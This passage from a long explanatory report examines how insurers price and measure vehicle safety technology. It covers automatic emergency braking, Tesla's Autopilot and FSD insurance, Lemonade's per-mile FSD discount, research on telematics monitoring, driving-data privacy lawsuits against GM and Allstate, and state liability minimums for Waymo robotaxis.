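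Manufacturers asked NHTSA to reconsider, and it made small changes that November. Their trade association called this "a disastrous decision" and sued in January 2025. The court put the case on hold while the new administration reviewed the rule. *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* describes NHTSA's November 24, 2026 proposal to move the deadline for major manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. The agency said 2025 models still had trouble avoiding contact at high speeds and in low light. The proposal is open for comment, so the 2029 deadline still applies.

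IIHS has meanwhile kept raising its own standard, introducing a tougher test in 2024 with higher speeds and with motorcycles and lorry trailers as targets. By February 2025, 22 of the latest 30 vehicles had earned a good or acceptable rating, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Reports Vehicle Manufacturers Make Big Strides in Front Crash Prevention* (2025). This suggests that manufacturers will improve a system to earn a rating well before a legal deadline. The ratings don't show whether these vehicles could meet the federal rule, which uses different tests.

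Work vehicles offer a rough comparison with passenger vehicles, because IIHS did not rate them for crash avoidance until October 2026. Marginal and poor ratings were common among the cargo vans and heavy-duty pickups it tested, which as a group lagged behind passenger vehicles (IIHS (2026)). At least one vehicle did well in each test, so the technology was available. One would expect this gap if ratings had led to improvements in passenger vehicles. But work vehicles are also heavier, their buyers have different priorities, and many federal standards do not apply to them, so ratings may explain only part of the gap.

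### Partial automation

Partial automation (Level 2) combines lane centering with adaptive cruise control. It steers and controls speed continuously while the driver supervises, whereas automatic braking acts only in an emergency. Researchers have found little sign that partial automation prevents additional crashes.

HLDI compared claims for Nissan Rogues and BMWs with different sets of equipment. Rogues with AEB and collision warning had 8% fewer property damage claims, and adding Nissan's partial automation system, ProPILOT Assist, brought no further reduction. BMW's system showed no significant extra benefit either. But claims data do not record the type of road, so a benefit on motorways could have been hidden by the many minor collisions on other roads.

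Jessica Cicchino of IIHS looked for such a benefit in police reports and found no clear evidence of one. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist ran into the car ahead 62% less often than Rogues with no crash avoidance features, while those with only AEB and adaptive cruise control did so 54% less often. But the apparent benefit was just as large on slower roads, where drivers have little reason to use the system. Below 37 mph, its lane centering works only when the car is following another vehicle.

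Cicchino then noticed that the differences were largest in the dark. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have better headlights, which reduce night-time crashes on their own. The headlights may explain some of the benefit that seemed to come from the automation. Cars sold with a new system often differ in other ways too, so an insurer that compared only their claims could easily reward the wrong feature.

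The cars in these studies were five to eleven years old, and newer systems could be better. But PARTS included models up to 2023 and still found no clear gain from lane centering. Vehicles with lane departure warning and lane keeping, which steers a drifting car back into its lane, had 5.3% fewer crashes in which a single vehicle left the road, compared with 4.4% fewer for vehicles that also had lane centering. Robotaxis differ because they do not depend on a supervising driver, and IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) is much more favourable to them.

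IIHS's main worry about partial automation is that drivers stop paying attention. Its *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (March 2024) rated one of 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor, including both of Tesla's. Testers covered the camera that watches the driver, looked away from the road and held a foam block the size of a phone. A good system should detect these behaviors, give two kinds of alert within 10 seconds and begin slowing the car within 35 seconds if the driver does not respond. It also should not operate if the driver is unbelted or has turned off AEB.

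Lexus's Teammate, the only system rated acceptable, began alerts after four seconds and an emergency slowdown after 16. IIHS expected the others to improve quickly, because in each category at least one system did well, and some fixes needed only a software update. But the ratings measure whether a system has the safeguards, which may not reduce crashes. HLDI would struggle to check whether they do, because its claims data do not show whether the automation was on.

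### Why discounts stayed small

An insurer cannot pass on savings that it does not make. HLDI's average loss costs are about $120 a year for property damage and $193 for injuries to others. The simplest set of features in the Mazda study, AEB with collision warning, was associated with 13% fewer property damage claims and 9% fewer injury claims. If the average claim stayed the same size, the saving would be:

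$120 × 0.13 + $193 × 0.09 ≈ $33 a year

The most comprehensive set reduced property damage claims by 39%, worth about $47 a year on the same assumption. Much of that extra benefit came from rear AEB, which stops a reversing car from hitting things. The set also reduced injury claims by 21%, though that result was not statistically significant. These savings are useful to an insurer with millions of customers, but few people would choose a car to save $33 a year.

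Even these figures overstate the savings. The systems mostly prevent cheap crashes, and their sensors are expensive to replace, so the average remaining claim costs more. Total losses for property damage still fell with every set of features that IIHS described. But a few features were associated with slightly higher losses for damage to the policyholder's own car, so an insurer would have had no saving from them to share on that coverage.

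Insurers also have trouble finding out which cars have the equipment. They can identify a car from its vehicle identification number (VIN), but HLDI's *2015–23 Mazda advanced driver assistance systems* (2025) explains that the VIN does not show optional features, so HLDI had to get a list from Mazda. An insurer without such a list would have to rely on what the customer reports or offer no discount.

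When insurers cannot tell which cars have the equipment, they can still base the price on a model's past claims. Suppose an optional braking system reduces claims by $30 a year per car, and half the owners of a model have it. Average claims for the model fall by $15 per car, and in time everyone's premium can fall by $15. Owners get this reduction whether or not they bought the system, so the premium gives them no reason to buy it.

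This problem disappears once AEB is standard, because every car of that model has it. But a discount can then no longer encourage buyers to add it. The saving becomes part of the model's ordinary rate, so a separate discount would count it twice. New models also have no claims history of their own, so insurers must at first guess how well their systems work.

Insurers want the same kind of evidence before they charge less for miles that a car drives itself. In July 2026 NAMIC, an association of mutual insurers, said insurers still needed credible data on how often these cars have claims, what causes the claims and how much repairs cost (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*).

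## How insurers priced Tesla's driver assistance

Some insurers have priced driver assistance without waiting for that kind of evidence, most openly with Tesla's systems. Tesla's Autopilot keeps the car in its lane and at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, while Full Self-Driving (FSD) also makes turns and responds to traffic lights. Despite FSD's name, both are Level 2 systems, which a human must supervise.

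### A rate rise and a discount in the same year

In 2017 AAA-The Auto Club Group, a US car insurer, said its rates for Teslas could rise by 30%. Its chief actuary, Anthony Ptasznik, had first noticed high losses in the company's own claims and then found the same pattern in HLDI's national data, according to Meier (2017), in *Auto Insurer Raises Rates for Teslas*. The Model S reportedly had 46% more claims than average, and each cost at least twice as much, according to Insurance Business' *Should Tesla cars be cheaper to insure?*

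Tesla called the analysis "severely flawed". It objected that HLDI had grouped the Model S with cars that were not its peers, including a Volvo station wagon that accelerates much more slowly. It also said the analysis ignored its cars' excellent federal crash-test scores and the benefits of Autopilot.

Most of these objections should not have changed the insurer's mind. If fast acceleration leads to more crashes, insurers have reason to charge more for fast cars. Good crash-test scores should mean fewer injury claims, but not fewer collisions or cheaper repairs. Tesla's objection about Autopilot was stronger. A Tesla might crash more often than a Volvo and still crash less with Autopilot than without it. HLDI's figures could not show whether Autopilot helped, because they covered Teslas from the 2014–16 model years regardless of how much their owners used it.

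That June, HLDI published another comparison, which adjusted for how far people drove each car. For damage to the owner's own car, IIHS's *Status Report* (2017) gives the Model S 37% more claims than other large luxury cars, with the average claim costing 64% more. Multiplying the two gives the difference in total losses:

1.37 × 1.64 ≈ 2.25

The Model S therefore cost more than twice as much in these claims. Electric power doesn't explain how often it crashed, because seven other electric models had fewer claims than their petrol versions. IIHS highlighted the car's acceleration and did not mention Autopilot.

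In December 2017 Direct Line, Britain's largest car insurer, was offering Tesla drivers a 5% discount for switching Autopilot on. Hussain (2017) reported for Reuters that Direct Line thought it was too early to say whether Autopilot's safety record justified lower premiums, and gave the discount to encourage drivers to use the system and to help with research. Tesla also referred customers to Direct Line and supplied it with information about the cars. Root, a US start-up, already had a similar offer in nine states, according to Futurism's *Insurance Companies Are Now Offering Discounts*.

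Direct Line could not have learned much quickly about Autopilot's effect on claims. Industry figures suggested that Britain had a little over 4,500 Teslas capable of using Autopilot. At the recent US average of two property damage claims per 100 cars a year, they would produce about 90 claims annually. Chance alone could easily move that total by ten in either direction, while a 5% reduction would remove only four or five claims. Direct Line also insured only some of the cars, so it would have had even fewer claims to study.

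The two insurers disagreed less than their prices suggest. AAA based its higher rate on past claims for the whole car, while Direct Line offered its discount to learn about one feature, so the same driver could reasonably have received both.

### Tesla as its own insurer

Tesla first responded to high premiums by working with friendlier insurers through a programme called Insure My Tesla. In 2019 it began selling insurance itself. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, had described the plan as "revolutionary insurance", but Zawacki (2021) found that state rules on filing prices and policy forms were slowing Tesla down, as they do other new entrants.

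At first Tesla mostly acted as an agent, and another insurer, State National, wrote the policies. State National's share of the business fell from 85% in 2022 to 24% in 2025 as Tesla moved customers to its own insurance companies, according to S&P Global (2026).

In many states Tesla bases part of the premium on a Safety Score, which it calculates from the car's records of behaviour such as hard braking and following too closely. The score mainly measures how the human drives, so a low premium for a high score is weak evidence of how well FSD drives.

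A manufacturer ought to have advantages as an insurer. Tesla already holds driving data that other insurers have to ask for. If a part costs too much to repair, Tesla can also redesign it and keep the savings, whereas an outside insurer can only raise the premium and hope that the manufacturer responds.

So far Tesla has not turned these advantages into good results. An insurer's loss ratio is the share of premiums that goes on claims. Tesla's was 100.4% in 2025, which means that claims used up all the premiums before Tesla paid any of the costs of running the business. The average for US private car insurance was 61.5%. To reach that average with the same claims, Tesla would have had to charge 63% more:

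100.4 ÷ 61.5 ≈ 1.63

The gap has stayed near 40 percentage points for three years, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Premiums Soared in 2025 With Loss Ratios Worse Than Industry* (2026).

But Tesla's three insurance companies have had very different results. The loss ratios below are from S&P Global, and the underwriting results, which also count expenses, are from Coverager's *Tesla's licensed carriers report 2025 results*.

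| Insurer | States | Loss ratio, 2024 | Loss ratio, 2025 | Underwriting result, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Insurance Company | California, Illinois | 116.8% | 115.6% | −$188.6 million |
| Tesla General Insurance | Arizona, Nevada, Oregon, Virginia | 105.1% | 76.4% | +$7.7 million |
| Tesla Property & Casualty | Texas and six others | 98.6% | 66.7% | +$33.8 million |
| US private car insurance | All | 66.1% | 61.5% | |

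Outside California and Illinois, Tesla's insurers made money in 2025. The losses were almost entirely in California, where Tesla's own premium volume rose nearly sevenfold in a year as it took over State National's customers. The overall loss ratio is therefore poor evidence about Tesla's technology. A high ratio can result from frequent crashes, expensive repairs or premiums that are too low, and the ratio alone does not show which. Stumpf (2025), in *Even Tesla's Insurance Arm Is Getting Wrecked Right Now*, suggested that not even Tesla could repair its cars affordably.

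A manufacturer may also accept losses that would worry an ordinary insurer. Cheap insurance helps sell cars, and some of what Tesla's insurers spend on repairs presumably returns to the company when it sells the parts. But Tesla does not seem to have planned the 2025 loss, which it attributed to a higher loss ratio than it had expected, along with commissions and the cost of growth.

The more serious problem with a manufacturer insuring its own cars is that fewer software faults may come to light in court. An outside insurer that suspects such a fault can pay the claim and then sue the manufacturer to recover the money, but Tesla's insurers have little reason to sue Tesla.

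Regulators have so far objected to more ordinary failings. The Texas Department of Insurance's *Consent Order* (2026) fined Tesla's insurer $100,000 after the department reviewed 39,481 claims and found that the company had paid about 10% of them late. In 2025, California's regulator threatened to suspend a Tesla insurer's authority to do business there over its handling of claims. Beinsure's *Tesla Insurance blocked in New York over Tesla-only auto coverage* (2026) reported that New York turned down Tesla's application to sell car insurance because it would have covered only Teslas.

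### Lemonade's half-price miles

Lemonade, a New York company that sells home, pet and car insurance, made a much larger bet on Tesla's software. On January 21, 2026, it announced a policy that charges about 50% less per mile driven with FSD on. It expected to cut the rate further as Tesla released better software, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurtech Lemonade Starts Autonomous Car Product With Tesla's Data* (2026).

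With the customer's permission, Lemonade collects data through Tesla's Fleet API, which lets outside companies read information from the car. The data show which miles FSD drove and which the human drove, so the customer doesn't have to install a device or report mileage. Lemonade says it also uses the car's sensor data in its pricing models. One policy can cover a household's Teslas and its other cars.

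Sales began in Arizona on January 26 and in Oregon a month later. Colorado followed in June, and Lemonade (2026) announced the Missouri launch on September 2. Sales had also begun in Indiana by then, and Lemonade reported sales in six states by November 5.

At first the policy required Hardware 4, a recent generation of Tesla's onboard computer, and firmware version 2025.44.25.5 or newer. In October Lemonade (2026) extended it in some states to cars with the older Hardware 3, if they ran V14 Lite, a version of FSD.

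The saving on the whole bill is much less than half. In Lemonade's pay-per-mile policies, customers pay a fixed monthly charge plus a few cents for each mile, as Hurst (2025), in *Lemonade Auto Insurance Review 2026*, explains. Suppose the fixed charge is $60 and the rate is 6 cents a mile. Someone who drives 1,000 miles in a month, all of them manually, pays:

$60 + 1,000 × $0.06 = $120

If FSD drives 600 of those miles at half price, the bill becomes:

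$60 + 400 × $0.06 + 600 × $0.03 = $102

That is a 15% cut. Even a customer who used FSD for every mile would pay $90, or 25% less, because the fixed charge stays the same.

Tesla owners also pay more than most drivers for insurance before any discount. *Lemonade expands Tesla FSD insurance to Colorado* (Recamara, 2026) cites an average of $4,149 a year to insure a Tesla, against $2,513 for all vehicles, and attributes the gap mainly to repair costs. A 15% discount would lower the Tesla average to about $3,530, and a 25% discount would lower it to about $3,110, still well above the national average. But those discounts would save the owner about $620 or $1,040 a year, compared with the roughly $33 a year that an insurer might save from automatic braking, so a discount like Lemonade's could plausibly affect what people do.

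Lemonade's November highlights gave no loss figure for the FSD policy. The company's car insurance as a whole had a loss ratio of 76% in the third quarter of 2025, before the policy launched. A year later, *Lemonade posts premium growth but still losing money* (Cueto, 2026) reported that the company's overall loss ratio was rising, and *Insurtech Lemonade Posts $43.7M Loss for Q3* (Hemenway, 2026) reported that its quarterly net loss had grown from $37.5 million to $43.7 million. Neither change is much evidence about FSD, since Lemonade also insures homes and pets and has been expanding quickly.

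### Does half the price mean half the risk?

Lemonade justifies the discount with Tesla's own figures, which show 52% fewer crashes overall with FSD. The reduction is only 14% on highways, compared with 63% on other roads, but the discount is the same on both. A customer who uses FSD only for a highway commute therefore pays half price for those miles, although by Tesla's account the system makes a modest difference there.

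Lemonade's managers told investors on a call that the 50% discount came from data they had analysed themselves, and that public figures pointed to savings at least as large (Phillips 2026, *Why One Insurer Is Charging Half Price for Every Mile*). But Lemonade announced its connection to Tesla's cars only in December 2025, about six weeks before the launch, so it probably had few FSD crashes of its own to analyse by then.

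Drivers also choose when to use FSD, which can make it look safer than it is. Suppose that FSD has no effect on safety, and that there is one crash per million miles on motorways and four per million on other roads. If 80% of FSD miles are on motorways, but only 40% of manual miles are, the crash rates per million miles are:

FSD: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6

Manual: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 2.8

In this example, FSD appears to prevent 43% of crashes even though it prevents none. Tesla's separate figures for highways and other roads remove some of this distortion, but some would remain if drivers switched the system off in heavy rain or took over at difficult junctions. The comparison also depends on how Tesla counts crashes in which the driver took over a second or two before impact. Because a human supervises FSD, even a perfect comparison would measure the software and the driver together.

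An insurer can make money without knowing how well FSD drives. If FSD miles produce half as many claims because people use the system on easy roads, a 50% discount may be commercially sound, but it would not show how well the software drives. Lemonade would then need to charge more for manual miles, because they would be harder than average.

Lemonade depends on Tesla for both the published crash figures and the record of whether a person or the software was driving, and Tesla benefits from a discount that makes its software more attractive. Recamara cites research by the investment bank William Blair, which concluded that insurers need to assess particular models, systems and software versions. That is hard when the software keeps changing, because by the time enough claims have come in to judge one version, many customers will be using another.

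The discount also seems to attract customers. Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Lemonade Pitches Tesla Drivers Cheaper Rates for FSD Use* (2026) described Lemonade as trying to capitalise on interest in the technology. Lemonade told investors that shoppers were about 70% more likely to become customers when offered the FSD policy than when offered a comparable policy without FSD pricing. A small insurer might accept thin margins, or even losses, for that growth. Lemonade's car premiums were running at about $239 million a year in mid-2026, roughly a sixth of what Tesla's insurance business took in during 2025.

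Still, Lemonade will have to pay if it is wrong, because it passes only about 18% of its business to reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) and keeps most of the risk. That makes the discount better evidence than Tesla's advertising, although it shows only what one company was willing to bet on a new and fairly small line of business.

In 2024, IIHS rated the safeguards in both of Tesla's systems poor. NHTSA began investigating FSD crashes in poor visibility that October, and a year later it opened another investigation into reports that cars using FSD had run red lights and broken other traffic laws. Both investigations were under way when Lemonade launched its policy. Lemonade's discount is compatible with these concerns, because FSD could have fewer crashes on average and still have a dangerous fault in low sun or fog. An insurer can include the cost of a rare fault in its average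 price, but a safety regulator is supposed to get the fault fixed.

### Did the prices change Tesla's behaviour?

No account of these decisions describes Tesla redesigning a car or delaying software because of an insurance price. When AAA raised its rates, Tesla disputed the comparison and pointed customers to other insurers. Two years later, it was selling insurance itself. High premiums may well have encouraged that move, and if so, they had a clearer effect on who insured Teslas than on the design of the cars.

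Tesla seems to influence Lemonade more than Lemonade influences Tesla. Tesla releases software, and Lemonade decides which versions to cover and how much to charge. Lemonade excludes older firmware, but updating is free and easy, so the exclusion puts hardly any pressure on Tesla. Lemonade has promised lower prices if FSD improves, but has not said what it would do if a new version is worse.

The premium also has little effect on design because the owner pays it. It affects Tesla only if expensive insurance reduces car sales. Product liability could affect Tesla more directly, and in 2025 a jury held the company partly to blame for a fatal Autopilot crash.

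Lemonade's discount is more likely to change how much people use FSD, because they pay less for each mile the software drives. If FSD halves the risk, the extra use should prevent crashes. But the price is the same on every road, so the discount also rewards people for using FSD on any roads where it is more dangerous than a careful driver.

Tesla once limited the release of FSD using its Safety Score, a measure of driving that it also uses in its insurance. In October 2021 it began offering a test version to more owners, starting with those who had a perfect score. It gradually lowered the required score, and by the end of 2022 any North American owner who had paid for FSD could have it. An outside insurer could have insisted on a similar restriction only if Tesla had needed that insurer's cover.

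NHTSA had more success in changing the product. After the agency investigated crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and sent them a software update with more warnings for inattentive drivers.

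## Telematics: paying for how people drive

Lemonade uses a Tesla's data to tell when software is driving, but most car insurers that use telematics monitor how a person drives. Economists have studied in some detail how this monitoring affects claims. Its effect is easier to isolate than a braking system's, because monitoring often stops after a few months while the driver and the car stay the same. Comparing the two periods helps separate how monitoring changed people's driving from what kind of drivers signed up for it.

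### From sensor to premium

The data can come from a device the driver plugs into the car, from an app on the driver's phone, or from the car's own internet connection. A plug-in device typically records mileage, speed, braking and the time of day. *Breaching the privacy of connected vehicles network* (2019) explains that insurers turned to phone apps partly because devices are expensive to install and maintain. Phones are cheaper but less reliable, since the phone's owner may be a passenger.

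The insurer then turns months of trips into a score. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) describes one large US insurer that told customers that driving a lot, driving at night, speeding and braking hard would all count against them, but not how much each mattered. The score predicted claims. In the six months after monitoring ended, the fifth of drivers with the best scores had 60% fewer claims than customers who had not been monitored, and the worst fifth had 40% more.

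Insurers want such scores because claims are too rare to reveal much about a driver. The average customer in this study made a liability claim about once in ten years. If claims arrive at random, the chance of having none in three years is:

Average driver: e^(−0.3) ≈ 74%

Driver with twice the average risk: e^(−0.6) ≈ 55%

More than half of drivers who are twice as risky as average would therefore still have a clean record after three years. A few months of braking data can help identify them much sooner.

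Programmes differ in how long the monitoring lasts. The insurer that Jin and Vasserman studied let new customers plug in a device for up to six months. They got an average of 4.6% off their first premium for taking part, and their score then raised or lowered every later premium, with a typical discount of about 7%. On the average six-month liability premium of $380, that is about $17 off at first and $27 off at each renewal.

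With continuous pricing, the insurer keeps recording how the driver drives and adjusting the price, as Lemonade does when it charges by the mile. By contrast, once a six-month trial ends, the score brings no further reward for driving safely. Continuous pricing preserves that incentive, but the driver has to accept being monitored for as long as the policy lasts.

### Widely offered, less widely accepted

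Progressive, one of the largest US car insurers, began a trial in Texas in 1998 that used GPS to charge people according to when, where and how much they drove. It later switched to a simpler plug-in recorder, and by 2011 was advertising it nationally as Snapshot. Insurers at that time promised that monitoring would not raise anyone's rates, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Insurers try basing rates on individual cars' data*. But the programme that Jin and Vasserman studied, in data from 2012 to 2016, could impose surcharges as well as discounts.

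By 2017, insurers with over 60% of the US market offered some form of monitoring, but far fewer customers used it. Jin and Vasserman cite a consultancy's estimate that monitored policies made up less than 4% of the market in 2014. In 2017, PropertyCasualty360's *Big data set to rewrite the UBI playbook* put the share at 10–20% of US drivers. The increase is so large that the two estimates may not have counted the same policies. Both are well below a forecast that telematics would cover up to 30% of American vehicles and 60% of British ones by 2020. In 2018, PropertyCasualty360's *Should UBI remain a niche auto insurance market* still described monitored drivers as the exception.

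Rising premiums have since made Americans more interested in telematics, according to Money's *Usage based car insurance gaining customers* (2024). Consumers' Checkbook's *Should You Give Up Your Privacy to Save on Auto Insurance* reports that many insurers advertise savings of as much as 30% or 40%. Because those are maximums, the 7% in Jin and Vasserman's study is a better guide to what an ordinary driver might have received, at least a decade ago.

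In Britain, telematics has become mainly a product for the young. Consumer Intelligence's *Telematics in decline* found that telematics brands had become less competitive overall but remained strong among drivers under 25. It suggests that cheap policies with reduced cover may have displaced telematics among older drivers. Young drivers also have the most to gain, because an insurer that knows only their age will charge even the careful ones a high price.

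Italy's government has done more to promote telematics. A 2017 law requires insurers to offer a discount to drivers who accept a "black box", which insurers also value as evidence against fraudulent claims. Because of this law, high take-up would be weaker evidence that drivers like being monitored, or that insurers would have offered the discount anyway.

### Safer driving or safer drivers?

Monitored customers have fewer claims than others, but that alone does not show that monitoring prevents crashes. Careful drivers have more reason to sign up, because they expect a good score. If monitoring attracted careful drivers without changing how anyone drove, the insurer would make fewer payouts and its rivals would make more, but the number of crashes would stay the same.

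Jin and Vasserman had records on more than a million customers in 22 states, which let them estimate how much of the difference was due to each cause. They compared monitored drivers' claims during the trial with their claims afterwards, then subtracted the change over the same period among unmonitored customers, in case claims were rising or falling for everyone.

Monitored drivers made 0.009 fewer claims in the six months of the trial than in later six-month periods, a reduction of 23%. The device was in the car for only 142 days on average, or about 78% of that time. For a full six months of monitoring, the reduction would be:

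23% ÷ 0.78 ≈ 29.5%

This is the source of the finding that drivers become about 30% safer while monitored. During the trial, the whole gap between monitored and unmonitored drivers was 0.014 claims, after adjusting for what the insurer already knew about them. Safer driving therefore accounts for:

0.009 ÷ 0.014 ≈ 64%

The other 36% was sorting, meaning that people who signed up were already safer than they looked on paper.

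Two checks support the result. Jin and Vasserman repeated the comparison between later periods, when nobody was being monitored, and found that claims in the two groups moved together. They also looked only at liability claims, which drivers can't easily hide because someone else has suffered the damage. The insurer supplied the data, and the Geneva Association, a research body funded by insurers, helped pay for the work, but permission to publish did not depend on the results.

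It is less clear that the discount caused the improvement. The device beeped when it detected bad driving, and the insurer sent reminders by text. People may also drive better because they know someone is watching. Jin and Vasserman could not separate these effects from the discount's effect. They also warn that a 30% improvement is probably more than the average driver would achieve, because those who declined may be less able to change how they drive.

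The effect on all of the insurer's customers was much smaller. Only about 10–20% of new customers completed the trial. Taking 15% as typical, monitoring reduced claims among all new customers in their first six months by at most:

0.15 × 23% ≈ 3.5%

After that, the devices came out and the improvement disappeared.

Claims records show that something changed, but not what drivers did differently. *Sensor Data and Behavioral Tracking* (Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu, 2019) used sensor readings, following customers of another programme for up to 26 weeks. Hard braking fell by an average of 21% over six months, while mileage did not change significantly. Insurers had told the Los Angeles Times that monitoring would at the very least make people drive less. The result is not surprising in hindsight, since leaving more room behind the car ahead is easier than giving up a commute.

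This study has no sensor readings from before customers joined, or from customers who never did, so the researchers had to infer improvement from changes during the programme. Jin and Vasserman's study does not have this weakness. Drivers could also learn to improve their readings without becoming any safer. Jin and Vasserman found that claims fell, which makes that less of a worry, though their finding comes from a different sample.

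Reimers and Shiller (2019), in *The Impacts of Telematics on Competition and Consumer Behavior in Insurance*, tested whether monitoring programmes affected fatal crashes overall, using the fact that insurers introduced them in different states at different times. They found a "meaningful impact". They got similar results in *Welfare Implications of Proprietary Data Collection* (2018), a working version of the paper, when they used state insurance regulations to predict when programmes would start. This guards against the possibility that insurers chose states where roads were already getting safer.

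An effect large enough to detect in state crash figures is hard to square with how few people took part. If 4% of drivers were monitored and each became 30% safer, crashes would fall by:

0.04 × 30% = 1.2%

Fatal crashes vary by more than that from year to year for other reasons. The start dates are also doubtful. Reimers and Shiller took them from insurers' public filings, but Jin and Vasserman found that, for the insurer they studied, the filings dated the programme up to four years too early in some states, largely because the insurer had been running small tests. Such errors would more often hide a real effect than create a false one, but they make the estimated size of the effect hard to trust. In an earlier version of their paper, *Proprietary Data, Competition, and Consumer Effort* (2018), Reimers and Shiller called the benefits short-lived, which fits what happened to claims after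 the drivers in Jin and Vasserman's study unplugged their devices.

### Why most drivers decline

In theory, voluntary monitoring could spread until hardly anyone felt free to refuse, a process economists call unravelling. Suppose an insurer has three customers whose claims cost it $200, $400 and $600 a year. It can't tell them apart, so it charges each of them $400. The cheapest customer accepts monitoring and gets a lower price. The remaining two cost $500 on average, so their price rises to $500, and now the $400 customer has a reason to accept too. Anyone who still refuses must be the $600 customer, so the insurer charges them $600.

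It did not happen in Jin and Vasserman's data, partly because people dislike being monitored. They estimate that the average customer would need about $93 to make up for the loss of privacy, the effort of driving carefully and the bother of deciding. A typical participant gets $17 for joining and $27 at each renewal, so would have to renew three times, which means staying with the company for two years, to come out ahead. Of those who started, 27% did not finish, and nearly all of them left during a two-month grace period, when the insurer was telling them what discount to expect.

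Competition protected drivers who refused monitoring. If the insurer had charged them more, they could have bought a cheap policy elsewhere, and until late 2016 no other insurer offered monitoring in the three states that Jin and Vasserman modelled in detail. The average customer was giving up $284 a year by not switching, but the option to switch was still enough to stop the insurer from penalising refusal.

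Competition also affects whether an insurer collects the data. The insurer pays for the device and the initial discount, and expects to recover the money later by keeping careful drivers whom its rivals cannot identify. Jin and Vasserman modelled one company in three states and simulated a rule that would make the scores public. In their simulation, rivals bid for the best drivers, the insurer had less reason to pay for monitoring, and customers ended up worse off. In practice, rivals responded with their own programmes, and Reimers and Shiller found that this eroded the early profits.

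Insurers and customers were competing over modest benefits. Jin and Vasserman put the programme's combined gain to the insurer and its customers at $13.30 a year per customer, or 1.7% of the premium.

### Data collected without asking

An insurer can buy driving data from a company that already has it instead of paying drivers for it. General Motors (GM) collected such data through OnStar, its connected-car service, and a feature called Smart Driver. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, alleged that GM had used a misleading enrolment process and had sold precise location and driving data from millions of vehicles without proper consent.

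GM sold the data to two brokers, which used it to create risk scores for car insurers, according to *Privacy Without Remedy* (2026), a study of data brokers. Many GM customers then paid higher premiums or could not get insurance. The New York Times exposed the practice in 2024, according to Engadget's *FTC finalizes GM punishment over driver data sharing scandal*.

Scores like these may help an insurer sort drivers, but as Jin and Vasserman point out, monitoring gives people an incentive to drive more carefully only if they know about it. Drivers who didn't know that GM was selling their data had no reason to brake more gently. They also couldn't challenge a wrong score, such as one based on someone else's driving.

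GM settled, and the FTC made its order final in January 2026. For five years, GM may not disclose drivers' location or behaviour data to consumer reporting agencies, which compile reports on individuals for insurers and lenders. For 20 years, it must get drivers' express consent before it collects, uses or shares data from their cars, with exceptions such as sending a location to emergency services. It must also let people obtain their data and ask GM to delete it. The order applies to GM and OnStar but not to the insurers that used the scores.

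Texas had already sued GM in state court in August 2024, and the FTC's settlement did not resolve that case. The state alleges that dealers led buyers to believe they had to enrol in the OnStar products that collected the data (Claims Journal, 2024), and that insurers used the data to raise premiums and to drop or refuse customers (Bloomberg Government, *Texas Accuses GM, OnStar of Violating Drivers' Data Privacy*, 2024).

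In January 2025 Texas sued an insurer, Allstate, and its data subsidiary Arity, alleging that they had disregarded consent entirely. According to Claims Journal's *Texas Lawsuit Alleges Allstate Illegally Collects Driver Data* (2025), the state says that Arity's software, hidden inside other companies' phone apps, tracked more than 45 million people. Allstate allegedly used the data in its own underwriting and sold it to other insurers.

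So far the Texas case has mostly been about whether Texas courts have jurisdiction over the defendants. In April 2025 a judge dismissed the parent company, Allstate Corporation, and one of the Arity companies, Arity 875, because neither is headquartered or incorporated in Texas (MLex's *Texas court lacks jurisdiction over Allstate, subsidiary, judge says* (2025)). Texas had sued six companies in the group, so the dismissals did not end the case. An appeals court heard arguments about Arity 875 on May 21, 2026, and its justices seemed divided, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Defense to Paxton App Tracking Suit Splits Texas Court* (2026).

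Drivers have made more progress in a proposed class action in federal court in Chicago. On March 3, 2026, the judge dismissed three of their claims and let the rest proceed, according to *Allstate Driving Data Privacy Litigation*, a page by Keller Rohrback, one of the law firms suing Allstate. Neither that ruling nor the ones in Texas decided whether Allstate broke the law. Allstate listed both disputes among its pending cases in its first-quarter 2026 report and told investors it did not expect any of those cases to have a material effect on its finances.

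Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue have argued that insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than governments. In *Exploring the Resistance to Data Technology* (2023), Ben-Shahar argues that opposition to tracking, including regulators' restrictions and drivers' own reluctance, leads to avoidable deaths. Jin and Vasserman's results partly support him, since drivers who agreed to be monitored had fewer crashes while monitored. The results do not show that reluctant drivers would improve as much, and they do not support collecting data in secret.

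A consent rule still allows the kind of monitoring that Jin and Vasserman studied, because every monitored driver had agreed to take part. Under the FTC's order, GM can still share driving data if the driver agrees and the recipient is not a consumer reporting agency. But requiring consent makes the data more expensive, because an insurer will probably have to offer the driver something in return.

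## Insuring and measuring Waymo's robotaxis

Robotaxis have no driver whose braking an insurer could score. The company that runs the fleet decides which software to use and which streets to serve, and it is the obvious party to sue after a crash. If insurers can make automated driving safer through their policies, a robotaxi fleet is a good place to look for evidence of this.

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. It opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By October 2025 it was providing more than 250,000 paid trips a week with about 1,500 vehicles, according to Insurance Journal's *Alphabet’s Waymo to Launch Autonomous Ride-Hailing Service in London in 2026* (2025).

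### How much cover the law requires

Smith (2026), in *State Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Insurance*, a briefing for Connecticut's legislature, counted 38 US states with rules on liability cover for automated vehicles. PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026) describes the minimums as running from $750,000 in Arkansas to $5 million in California. That range is misleading, because 19 of the 38 states require only what they require of ordinary cars. The minimums differ enormously between the states where Waymo was carrying passengers in 2025:

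| State | Waymo's cities | Minimum liability cover |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Phoenix | $25,000 per injured person, $50,000 for all injuries in a crash, $15,000 for property |
| Texas | Austin | $30,000, $60,000 and $25,000 |
| Georgia | Atlanta | $100,000, $300,000 and $50,000 |
| California | San Francisco, Los Angeles | $5 million |

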